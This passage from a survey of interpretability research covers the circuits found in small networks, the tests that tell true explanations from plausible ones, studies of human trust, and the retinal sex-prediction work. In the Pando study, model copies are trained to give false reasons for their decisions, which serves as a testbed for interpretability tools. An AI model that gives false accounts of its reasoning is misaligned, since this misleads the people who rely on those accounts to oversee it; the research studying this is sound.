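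The most complete account so far, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also explains why training produces this arrangement. It studies an even simpler network, with one hidden layer and no attention, that adds on a 23-hour clock. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies. The frequency that begins strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights grows fastest, until it is the only one left. A single neuron gives a noisy answer, but the neurons' directions are balanced, so the noise cancels across them and the right sum wins by something like a majority vote.

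He and colleagues call this a "full mechanistic interpretation", and it fits that description better than any other account here. However, their main proofs are for neurons that square their input, while most of their experiments used the ordinary max(0, z). The learned method seems to be common. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures.

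### Curves in photographs

The best-known circuit in an image classifier is the one that detects curves in InceptionV1. It contains a group of neurons that each respond to curves facing a particular way. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Olah and others traced how the network builds these neurons from earlier ones that respond to short lines. A neuron for the top of a circle has positive weights for a rising line on the left, a level line in the middle and a falling line on the right. It has negative weights for lines that slope the wrong way in those places. Rotating this pattern gives the weights for a neuron that detects curves facing another way.

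To test this description, the researchers wrote a set of weights by hand, without copying the trained ones. The resulting neurons also detected curves, so the description is enough to build a working detector. This doesn't prove that the trained neurons do nothing else, and detecting curves is only part of InceptionV1's decision rule. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, point out that researchers have labelled InceptionV1's features very thoroughly but have explained only a small part of the network at the level of weights.

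### Planning in Sokoban

Taufeeque and colleagues studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Training rewarded the network for solving puzzles but never showed it how to plan.

The network's memory has 96 channels, each storing one number for every square on the board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all of them and found that 59 store planned moves. For example, a high number for a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box reaches that square, the player will push it right. Another 16 channels store the next move or the positions of objects. The remaining 21 showed no clear pattern.

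Because the plan was visible in single channels, the researchers could read from the weights how the network builds it:

1. The network marks the first squares of possible paths next to the boxes and targets.
2. It extends these paths a few squares at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it, so that another path can take over.
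4. Where two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

To test the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the channels had stored from earlier moves. Erasing the 59 planning channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen planning channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent. Editing the box channels made the network replace its move with one the researchers had chosen in 86 per cent of cases.

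They also made changes that only someone who understood the weights would think of. Cutting the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left two competing paths active at once. Strengthening the connections that extend paths by a factor of 1.4 let a network trained only on 10 by 10 boards solve a 40 by 40 puzzle. The second result is especially good evidence for the explanation, because they used it to predict correctly how to change what the network could do outside its training.

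Taufeeque and colleagues still describe their work as partial. It leaves 21 channels unlabelled, and many of the connections match the idealised pattern only roughly, with a shift or an extra square or two. The 10.5 per cent drop also shows that the channels outside the plan have some effect.

Other game-playing networks may not use such an orderly procedure. In 2024, researchers concluded that a network trained on moves from the board game Othello works out the state of the board from many separate rules, each covering only a few squares. A full account of a network like that could be a very long list of rules.

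### Measuring an explanation by what it can prove

These studies use different tests, so it is hard to compare how complete their explanations are. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a common measure based on how high an accuracy an explanation can guarantee for the model and how little calculation the proof takes.

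For example, if the two-input network from the earlier sections takes whole numbers from 0 to 100, there are 10,201 possible input pairs. Running the network on all of them would prove that it outputs yes exactly when the two numbers differ by at least 2, but would require no understanding of how it works. The weights show that both hidden neurons depend only on x1 − x2, which has 201 possible values. Checking those proves the same thing with about a fiftieth of the work.

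Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks give about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the one just below it in value, wherever the numbers appear in the list. They then copy the number that receives the most attention. The table shows the average accuracy that different proofs could guarantee.

| What the proof uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Calculations |
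|---|---|---|
| No explanation; runs all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | about 140 trillion |
| The network's separate paths, and the fact that order barely matters | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| The full explanation | 70.2% | about 2 million |

A small amount of understanding reduced the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowered the accuracy it guaranteed by less than five percentage points. The full explanation reduced the computation further, but the guaranteed accuracy fell much more. Some of the shorter proofs guaranteed almost nothing, even though the networks were almost always right. The full explanation leaves out small irregularities in the weights that look like noise, but a proof has to assume that these combine in the worst possible way. Over several steps, that worst case becomes far worse than anything that actually happens.

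*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they assess accuracy and simplicity together. Vague explanations also score worse, since the proof must assume the worst case for whatever they leave unspecified. In line with this, Gross and colleagues found that proofs of similar length gave higher guarantees for networks whose weights fitted the explanation better. But they suspect that the noise in a network often stays harmless for no short, readable reason. If so, a person could understand everything systematic about a network and still be unable to prove that it works.

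### Tiny networks that resist explanation

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC asks whether an explanation can predict a network's accuracy from its weights, without running the network on examples. This standard is less strict than a proof, because the prediction doesn't have to allow for the worst case.

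The networks that ARC studied most closely read a list of numbers and give the position of the second largest. The smallest has 10 parameters and handles lists of two. ARC divided this network's possible inputs into six regions where the network reduces to a simple formula, and calculated that it should make about one error in 13,000. The measured error rate was very close to this. ARC considers this network fully understood, and thinks it more or less understands a 32-parameter network that handles lists of three.

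The next network ARC worked on seriously has 432 parameters, handles lists of ten numbers and is 95.3 per cent accurate. Some of its 16 hidden neurons track the largest number so far, or the largest when one position is left out. ARC used this idea to build its own network by hand, which is 99 per cent accurate. However, the handmade network has 22 hidden neurons, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to them. ARC's analysis relied on five neurons with few strong connections, and most of the other 11 are more densely connected. The rebuilt curve detectors may have the same problem, because a working copy can be based on an idea that the original uses only in part.

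ARC says it would be a major breakthrough to predict this network's accuracy as efficiently as by testing it on random examples. That is a much higher standard than labelling the parts and checking the labels by ablation, and ARC doubts the field could meet it for most networks in the collection.

### Who guesses the algorithm?

Small size clearly helps, but it can't be the only factor. Nanda and colleagues' network has about 500 times as many weights as the one ARC failed to explain. The larger network is easier to describe because most of its neurons do the same kind of thing at different frequencies and angles, so one formula covers hundreds of them.

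Known mathematics also helps. The weights of the modular addition network look like noise until someone breaks them down into waves, with a technique much older than neural networks. In each of the main successes, people could also recognise the procedure once they had found part of it. Adding angles is familiar from clocks, and searching from both ends is a standard way to plan a route. But nobody has a formula for diagnosing retinal photographs that researchers could look for in the weights.

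Automating the search is one way to depend less on human guesses. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPS, a program that converts trained networks into Python code. It works on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a stored state. MIPS translates the states into whole numbers, lists how each input changes them and searches for short formulas that reproduce those changes. It produced working programs for 32 of 62 simple tasks, including 13 that the language model GPT-4 couldn't solve when asked to write a program. MIPS requires no human insight into the particular task, but it works only on networks whose states can be written as whole numbers.

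Another approach is to have AI agents guess what each part of a network does. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, gave agents 84 small circuits for tasks such as counting and sorting. The circuits came from networks that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, so Khan and colleagues could work out each part's role from the programs. The agents examined each part, proposed a role for it, tested the proposal by intervening on the network, and tried again if it failed.

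The best agent chose the right label for 79 per cent of the parts, and another correctly described 83 per cent of the tasks. These scores somewhat overstate the agents' ability, because there were only five labels and always choosing the most common one would have been right 44 per cent of the time. The best average score for written descriptions of the parts was 0.59 out of 1. The agents also didn't have to find the circuits, which had about two parts on average. The stronger agents usually made reasonable guesses but often tested them badly, with incomplete plans or code that didn't run. Newer models have since surpassed the ones these agents used, so agents can probably do better now.

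In a harder test, one agent correctly explained eight of ten parts of a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. A published study had already described this circuit, so the agent's answer may have come partly from its training data.

It isn't yet clear that agents benefit from looking inside networks. Barez and colleagues note that agents can also investigate a network by testing only its behaviour, and that existing tools for reading its internal activations have not given agents a clear advantage.

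## How can a true explanation be told from a plausible one?

The AI agents that Khan and colleagues tested often made a sensible guess about what part of a circuit does but checked it badly. People can make the same mistake by accepting an explanation because it matches what they expected, whether or not the network works that way.

Researchers can check any explanation with four tests of increasing strictness. They can compare its predictions with the network's outputs on ordinary inputs, then on unusual ones. They can use it to predict what will happen when they alter the network's parts, and they can try to rebuild the network's behaviour from the explanation alone. The table applies these tests to the two-input network from the earlier sections, which outputs yes when h1 + h2, the gap between its two inputs, exceeds 1.

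| Test | An explanation that fails it | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs (whole numbers from 0 to 4) | "Yes if the total is at least 5", which fits a heat map showing that both numbers matter equally | It matches the network on only 11 of 25 inputs |
| Unusual inputs (fractions) | "Yes if the numbers differ by at least 2", which matches all 25 ordinary inputs | The network also outputs yes for 0 and 1.2 |
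| Interventions | "The network squares the difference and checks whether the result exceeds 1", which matches on fractions too | Switching off the squaring step would remove every yes, but no single hidden neuron has that effect |
| Rebuilding | "h1 measures how far x1 exceeds x2, and something else handles the other cases", which correctly predicts the effect of switching off h1 | It gives no rule for the 10 inputs where x2 is larger |

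An explanation has to pass all four tests. A program that squares the difference would reproduce every answer, so the rebuilding test alone would not expose the mistake that the intervention reveals. With a large network, researchers can apply each test only to a sample of inputs and parts.

### Can people use explanations to predict a network?

An accurate explanation can still be unhelpful to the person reading it. Researchers use two kinds of prediction task to measure whether an explanation helps. In forward simulation, a person predicts the network's answer to a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the network's answer to it, then predicts the answer to an altered version of that input.

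In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) gave both tasks to 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The students predicted the networks' answers, first without explanations and then with them. Half of the networks' answers in the forward task were wrong, so students couldn't do well just by working out the right answer.

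Hase and Bansal tried four methods and a combination of them. LIME raised students' accuracy on the income task by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71 per cent. Explanations that pointed to a similar training example raised their accuracy on altered inputs by 9.5 points, from about 63 per cent. The other 18 comparisons showed no clear gain. With 20 comparisons, about one would look significant by chance, so both gains are uncertain. Students' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they would answer correctly.

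One failure shows why altered inputs are a harder test. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Anchor, a method that looks for words that are enough to determine the network's answer, picked out "bittersweet". The altered review replaced that word with "teary" and changed two others, and the network rated it negative. Anchor's explanation applied only to reviews that contained "bittersweet", so it didn't help predict the new rating. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 predictions for this review were right.

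Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger study with 1,150 online participants. Each participant saw images with a network's answers, usually with heat maps, and then predicted its answers to new images without maps. In one task, the network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the other two, networks told apart two families of leaves and two species of fox. As a control, some participants saw maps that highlighted eye-catching areas without using the network. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions after the last of three training sessions, for two of the six methods tested. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image.

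| Task | No map | Map made without the network | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62.9 | 61.4 | 84.1 | 78.0 |
| Leaves | 78.6 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 86.3 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 58.8 | 48.5 | 54.1 | 61.4 |

No method helped significantly with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows where to look but not what to look for. Knowing where to look is enough when the rule is "snow means wolf", but the two foxes look much alike even in the highlighted regions. Some methods that did best on the usual test of deleting the highest-scoring pixels were among the least useful to people.

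In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a simulated classifier with a known rule to test how accurate an explanation needs to be. The classifier sorted wavy lines by whether one short stretch contained a peak or a dip, so guessing would be right half the time. A heat map highlighted that stretch, but for some of the 200 participants, the researchers shifted the highlight so that it covered only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it.

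With perfect maps, people predicted 69 per cent of the classifier's answers. This fell to 62.5 per cent with 85 per cent overlap, though that drop could be due to chance. With the two least accurate maps, it fell to 54 and 52.5 per cent. Even with perfect maps, many participants did little better than guessing. Of the 23 who scored at least 80 per cent, only 12 could name the rule, and nine named a wrong one. This suggests that a person can predict a system well without knowing how it decides, although some people also find rules hard to put into words.

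Studies like these take time and money, so some researchers now use language models in place of human participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can answer without using the explanation, in which case a good score doesn't show that the explanation helped.

### Trust without accuracy

People's confidence in an explanation is a poor guide to its quality. In the study by Baer and colleagues, 37 per cent of those with the least accurate maps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, though their predictions were barely better than guesses. Among those with perfect maps, 59 per cent agreed.

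*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies, with 950 participants in total, of two methods that produce heat maps and two models that compare parts of a picture with patches from training images. When participants saw one bird identification with its explanation, they believed 66 to 76 per cent of the correct identifications and 54 to 67 per cent of the wrong ones. In another task, they saw four possible answers, each with a Grad-CAM map but no name, and chose the one they thought was correct. They chose correctly 71 per cent of the time when the network's answer was right and 26 per cent when it was wrong, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

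Nobody in *HIVE* judged the same answers without explanations, so the study can't show that the explanations caused the misplaced belief. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also argues that *HIVE* hid some of the information that the patch-comparing models use and asked people for finer ratings than they can reliably give. The objection about hidden information doesn't apply to the heat maps, which did no better at exposing errors.

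Other experiments separated the effect of the explanation from the effect of the answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 37 per cent of the time alone and 49.8 per cent after seeing an AI's answer. Adding an explanation barely changed their accuracy (48.8 per cent) but raised their confidence. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people gave up their own answer for an AI's different one. Among people with no experience of AI, 77 per cent switched after reading a written explanation when the AI was right, and 73 per cent when it was wrong. Among people with experience, the figures were 51 and 37 per cent, so they were somewhat better at telling good advice from bad.

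The results in medicine are more encouraging. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that diagnoses improved in 23 of the 34 studies that measured diagnostic performance, and did not change significantly in four. Some of those gains may come from the AI's answer rather than its explanation, because some studies gave doctors both at once. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* avoided this problem by giving 76 dermatologists the AI's answers first without explanations and then with them. Their average accuracy rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent when explanations were added, although 20 of them did worse. This shows that explanations can improve decisions, but not that the dermatologists could predict the network's answers or describe its rule.

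### Networks with a planted rule

With most networks, nobody knows the true rule, so nobody can check an explanation against it. Researchers can get around this by training a network to follow a rule they have chosen.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on 720 copies of a small language model. Each copy learned to answer yes or no from ten pieces of information, such as a car's colour and horsepower, using a hidden decision tree that depended on one to four of them. The researchers trained some copies to give their true reasons, some to give false reasons based on irrelevant information, and some to give no reasons. They then showed a more capable AI model ten of a copy's decisions and, in some tests, the output of one interpretability tool. That model wrote down a rule and used it to predict 90 more decisions.

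When the copies gave true reasons, asking them worked at least as well as any tool for examining their internals. When they gave false reasons or none, gradient-based scores improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that gradient scores depended mainly on whether a piece of information affected the decision, whereas the other tools' results depended mainly on what the information was. The autoencoders were existing ones made for the original model, which may have put them at a disadvantage. An automated search through 78 further experiments found only modest improvements on the gradient scores.

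A planted rule determines the network's answers but not the steps it takes to reach them. Zhong and colleagues don't claim that their models store decision trees. *InterpBench* (2024) goes further with 85 small transformers whose parts were trained to match the steps of known programs, so people can check whether a method finds the right parts. These networks may be tidier than ordinary ones, however, so a method that works on them may fail on others.

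Researchers can also plant features instead of rules. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations, each the sum of about 20 features from a list of 3,200. Each activation was only 100 numbers long, so the features overlapped heavily, and some were much more common than others. The researchers then trained four designs of autoencoder to find the features. All four reconstructed the activations fairly well, explaining about 71 per cent of their variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, which fixes the number of active features, recovered 43 per cent.

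When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them and the others almost none. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations well from the wrong parts. Most earlier tests used only about two features per number instead of 32, which made the features easier to find.

### Convincing stories from random networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signals appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many interpretability methods have a similar weakness, and recommends running each method on a network with random weights as well as on the trained one. Adebayo and colleagues applied this kind of test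 to heat maps.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model described each learned feature and then tried to identify, from the description, which words activated it. In many cases the descriptions for random networks scored about as well as those for trained networks.

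A random network scrambles its input, but it scrambles the same word in a similar way each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word. A description such as "activates on the word 'Tuesday'" is then easy to test. When Heap and colleagues gave each word fresh random numbers every time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance. They also found that features in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words, while those in random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few. The scores had missed this difference. Other researchers had found clear gaps between trained and random networks in small language models and in models that play chess.

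Korznikov and colleagues randomized the autoencoder instead of the network. In one version, the dictionary entries stayed fixed at random directions. In another, each entry could be trained but had to stay close to its random starting direction. The second version's descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder, and it matched or beat the ordinary one at changing a single fact, such as the country a city is in, while leaving other facts alone.

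That comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because an entry could turn by up to 37 degrees and still count as close to its starting direction, which leaves room for learning. The completely fixed version explained 58 per cent of the variation in activations, against 85 per cent for an ordinary autoencoder, and scored about 0.6 instead of 0.73 at changing facts. But it did equally well on at least one standard test, which looks for a single feature that detects a concept such as positive sentiment. At least one of more than 70,000 random features is likely to match such a concept by luck.

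Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of autoencoders in general. Some tests do separate learned features from random ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes one in which a language model has to work out who received something, as in "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to". Trained dictionaries were much better than random ones at controlling which name the model chose. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), learned features clearly outperformed a random dictionary of the same size at matching biomedical terms.

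Researchers can check the tests themselves in a similar way. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses planted features to build one autoencoder that is perfect by design and several that are deliberately scrambled. A test that can't rank the perfect one first does not measure whether an autoencoder has found the right features.

### Neurons that seem to change their meaning

People can misread even a trained network if they look at too narrow a range of inputs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, a language model. The top sentences for neuron 221 shared an obvious pattern, but when the researchers searched other collections of text, they found different patterns that were just as convincing. They concluded that a neuron can seem to represent one simple concept when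 it represents something much more complicated.

In the two-input network, for instance, the neuron h1 seems to measure how large x1 is if x2 is 0 in every example. If x1 is always 4, the same neuron seems to measure how small x2 is. Each description is accurate for its own set of examples, but only "how far x1 exceeds x2" fits both sets.

One remedy is to use more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used text from many sources and studied neurons that promote one particular next word, which are more likely to behave consistently. The paper acknowledges that a neuron might still look simple if its strongest activations all came from one kind of text. Another remedy is to use the description to simulate the neuron's activation word by word, which is a stricter test than looking at the top examples. Bills and colleagues introduced this test in 2023, and Tigges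 and colleagues later used it.

### Interventions that work by the wrong route

Interventions can mislead too. In activation patching, a common intervention, researchers run a network on one input while replacing some of its activations with those from another. If the output changes to match the second input, the replaced activations seem to carry the relevant information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) showed that this conclusion can be wrong when researchers patch a combination of neurons.

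Their illustration is a network with one input, x, and three hidden neurons. The first neuron equals x but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but is always zero. The third also equals x, and it alone determines the output. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so an input of 1 gives neuron values of (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5.

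We can now patch the average of the first two neurons from the second input into the first. This raises the average from 0.5 to 2.5 by adding 2 to both neurons, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The patch produces this result by taking information from a neuron that has no effect on the output and passing it through one that is otherwise never active, even though it appears to have found where the network stores x.

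One way to reveal the illusion is to repeat the patch without the neuron that has no effect. The second neuron is zero for both inputs, so patching it alone changes nothing. Checking for an unusually large patch would not reveal the illusion, because this change is only half the size of the ordinary difference between the two sets of activations.

The same thing happened in a real language model on the task of naming who received something. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that patching one misleading direction in a layer cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent. Patching the whole layer, which should carry at least as much information, raised that preference by 8 per cent.

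A 2024 reply argued that such effects can still be meaningful. Comparing the effect of patching a direction with that of patching its whole layer isn't a decisive test either, because a direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine also had the larger effect. But a patch that works only by activating an unused route shows what the network could be made to do rather than what it normally does.

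Switching off one part of a network can make that part seem unimportant when it isn't. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes networks in which another part takes over when one stops working, so the output hardly changes even though the first part normally does the job. Researchers may have to switch off several parts together to notice this, and there are many combinations to test, since even 100 parts form 4,950 pairs.

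## Can people learn a rule that a network found?

People who understand a network's decision rule should be able to use it themselves. The clearest test uses a task that networks can do and people can't, because people can then improve only by learning something new. Researchers have tried this with retinal photographs and chess.

### Telling men's eyes from women's

In 2018 Poplin and colleagues trained a network to predict facts about patients, such as age and blood pressure, from photographs of the retina. It also predicted their sex with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.97. Doctors have looked into living eyes since the mid-1800s, but eye specialists had thought such a prediction inconceivable, according to *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021).

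The AUC is the chance that the network gives a higher "male" score to a random man's photograph than to a random woman's. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUC of 0.97 doesn't mean that the network classifies 97 per cent of photographs correctly. If the scores for men and women form two bell curves of equal width, the best possible accuracy on single photographs is:

accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC) / √2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For an AUC of 0.97, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.88, dividing by √2 gives 1.33, and Φ(1.33) gives a predicted accuracy of about 91 per cent. The formula's prediction is close for the network that Korot and colleagues trained, which had an AUC of 0.93. The predicted accuracy is 85 per cent, and the measured accuracy was 86.5 per cent.

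Heat maps gave only a rough idea of what Poplin's network used. They mostly highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, the bright spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Doctors who looked at the maps also reported highlighting around the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. The maps don't show how a man's optic disc differs from a woman's. Ophthalmologists proposed explanations ranging from tissue thickness to traces of mascara.

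Korot and colleagues suggest that their network relies on the fovea. On 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, its accuracy fell to 78.6 per cent overall, with 85.4 per cent where the fovea was healthy and 69.4 per cent where it was diseased. But eyes with a diseased fovea may have other damage too. The network was also 77 per cent accurate on 714 photographs that specialists had judged too poor to use, which suggests that some of its cues remain in images where doctors can't see the main structures properly.

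### A formula made of measurements

In 2020 Yamashita's group in Japan started from features that doctors can measure. They measured about 40 of these in each of 111 photographs, including the angles between vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour of the area around it. A weighted sum of the measurements predicted sex with 77.9 per cent accuracy. Korot and colleagues report this figure as an AUC of 0.78, which would correspond to an accuracy of only about 71 per cent.

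The group later used 42 measurements on a larger sample, 1,653 healthy eyes of people aged 40 or over on the Japanese island of Kumejima, and identified sex with 80.4 per cent accuracy. Of these measurements, 36 describe colour at nine places on the retina, and the others describe the positions of vessels, the fovea and the shape of the disc. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) report in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* that women tend to have more oval discs, vessels closer to the fovea and a greener area around the disc. They conclude that the measurements miss part of the difference between the sexes, because they take networks to be 97 per cent accurate, but that figure is an AUC of 0.97. The networks' accuracy is about 91 per cent, so the shortfall is 11 percentage points instead of 17.

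Because the measurements have names, researchers can relate them to anatomy. Women's eyeballs are shaped slightly more like a rugby ball, which brings the upper and lower vessels closer together. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* found that eyes with a more masculine score also tended to be longer, even among people of the same sex.

In the 2026 paper, the researchers looked for links between the score and health. Smokers had more masculine scores overall, but most smokers were men, and the difference disappeared within each sex. Women over 50 with high blood pressure or diabetes had more feminine scores than other women of that age. However, when they analysed all the factors together, only sex had a significant link to the score.

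The formula is a readable rule, but nobody can work out a weighted sum of 42 measurements by looking at a photograph, so a computer still has to apply it. The formula may also differ from the network's rule, because Yamashita's group chose most of the measurements based on what doctors already knew about eyes.

### Teaching one feature

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) instead started from a network in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, a reply to Yamashita's first paper. They trained a network that was 82.9 per cent accurate, then covered small parts of each photograph with a grey square to see where this changed its score. Covering the area around the optic disc strongly changed the score in 80 per cent of 120 photographs, and covering the centre of the macula, the region around the fovea, did so in about half.

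The researchers used the network to rule out one explanation for how it tells women's retinas from men's. In people with two X chromosomes, one is inactive in each cell, which might leave a patchy pattern of light-sensitive cells in women's retinas. People with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome, so they wouldn't have this pattern, but the network still classified 33 of 36 photographs of their retinas as female. The researchers also marked the disc and the fovea by hand in 15,000 photographs, but the size and position of these marks did not separate men from women.

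Researchers looked through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly and with high scores, and noticed that the angle between certain vessels differed between the classes. They built an online quiz to teach people this difference. It had a tutorial, 50 practice photographs with feedback and 50 test photographs without. The 210 people who finished it averaged 54 per cent correct, slightly better than chance. Ophthalmologists did no better than anyone else, and the best participants reached about 70 per cent.

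Dieck and colleagues conclude that the network uses features that people don't know about and may not be able to conceive of. The quiz is weak evidence for this, because people may just be bad at judging the angle. For example, some photographs had an almost level upper vein and a steep lower one, and people consistently got these wrong. Measuring the angle exactly with a program could show how well it predicts a person's sex.

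### From heat maps to a lesson

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, turned what a network had learned into a lesson for doctors in four phases. They first trained a network to tell men's eyes from women's on 3,306 photographs, using only healthy eyes so that the network couldn't rely on differences in how often men and women get certain illnesses. Its AUC was 0.66 on photographs from a public collection and 0.73 on photographs from a Vancouver hospital. A second network, trained on the same photographs with the labels shuffled, did no better than guessing.

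In the second phase, which they call Inspiration, they looked for ideas in two kinds of picture. The first was a heat map that combined Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation. It highlighted the vessels and the disc, but this is weak evidence, since Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation maps barely changed when they randomized a network's weights. The second was a photograph that a program had altered to raise the network's score for one sex. Raising the male score sharpened the disc's edge and added thick, tube-like structures that resembled vessels. Raising the female score made the disc fade.

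Delavari and colleagues used these pictures as a source of hypotheses rather than as explanations. They wrote down 14, such as "men have more branches in their retinal vessels" and "the area around the disc is darker in men".

In the third phase, they measured these features in 100 new photographs, and nine of the 14 differences were statistically significant. In the fourth phase, they measured those nine in another 400 photographs, corrected for the number of tests, and confirmed five. Men's vessels had a greater total length and more branches and branching points, and they covered more of the upper quarter of the retina nearest the temple. The area around the disc was also darker in men.

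Repeating the test on a second set of photographs kept the researchers from teaching doctors several differences that may not exist. The difference in branching points shrank from 0.98 standard deviations in the first set to 0.30 in the second, and the difference in how much of the whole retina the vessels cover shrank from 0.59 to 0.01.

They then tested 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people who had never worked with retinal photographs. Each question showed a man's retina beside a woman's, and the participant had to pick the man's. Everyone answered 100 questions, took a lesson of about 15 minutes and answered 100 more. The lesson described the new features with pictures and then gave 50 practice pairs with feedback.

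| | Before the lesson | During practice, with feedback | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Others | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Neither group did significantly better than chance at first, and both improved by about 14 percentage points. The ophthalmologists' years of experience examining eyes gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this to sexing day-old chicks, where novices also caught up with experts once they were told what to look for.

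The study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the described features. Everyone received both the description and the practice, so some people may have learned mainly from the feedback. The measured differences are also small. If we again assume bell curves, a person who judged the number of branching points perfectly would pick the right photograph in about 58 per cent of pairs. Using all five features perfectly would give about 65 per cent if they were independent, but branches and branching points are bound to overlap. The participants did slightly better than 65 per cent. They may have noticed something else during practice, or the test pairs may have differed more than the 400 measured photographs did.

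A more basic problem is that the third and fourth phases established that men's and women's eyes differ in these features, but did not test whether the network uses them. The researchers could have tested this by darkening the area around the disc in some photographs and checking whether the male score rose. DeGrave and colleagues ran a similar test when they swapped the letters on chest X-rays.

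### How much of the network's accuracy do people recover?

The table puts the results on one scale. "About" marks an estimate from the bell-curve formula.

| Who or what decides | Reported result | Accuracy on single photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Poplin's network, trained on 1.8 million photographs | AUC 0.97 | about 91% |
| Korot's network, on photographs from its own source | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Korot's network, on Moorfields photographs | 78.6% | 78.6% |
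| Dieck's network | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| Formula with 42 measurements | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Delavari's network, on two sets of photographs | AUC 0.66 and 0.73 | about 61% and 67% |
| Ophthalmologists after the lesson | 65.9% of pairs | about 61% |
| People who took the vessel-angle quiz | 54% | 54% |

A network's AUC is the share of pairs it would get right if it always picked the photograph with the higher male score, so it can be compared directly with the share that people get right. The ophthalmologists got 65.9 per cent right, which is 15.9 points above guessing. Delavari's network was 16 points above guessing on one set and 23 on the other, so the doctors' margin was between 70 and 100 per cent of the network's. Poplin's network was 47 points above guessing, and the doctors' margin was about a third of that.

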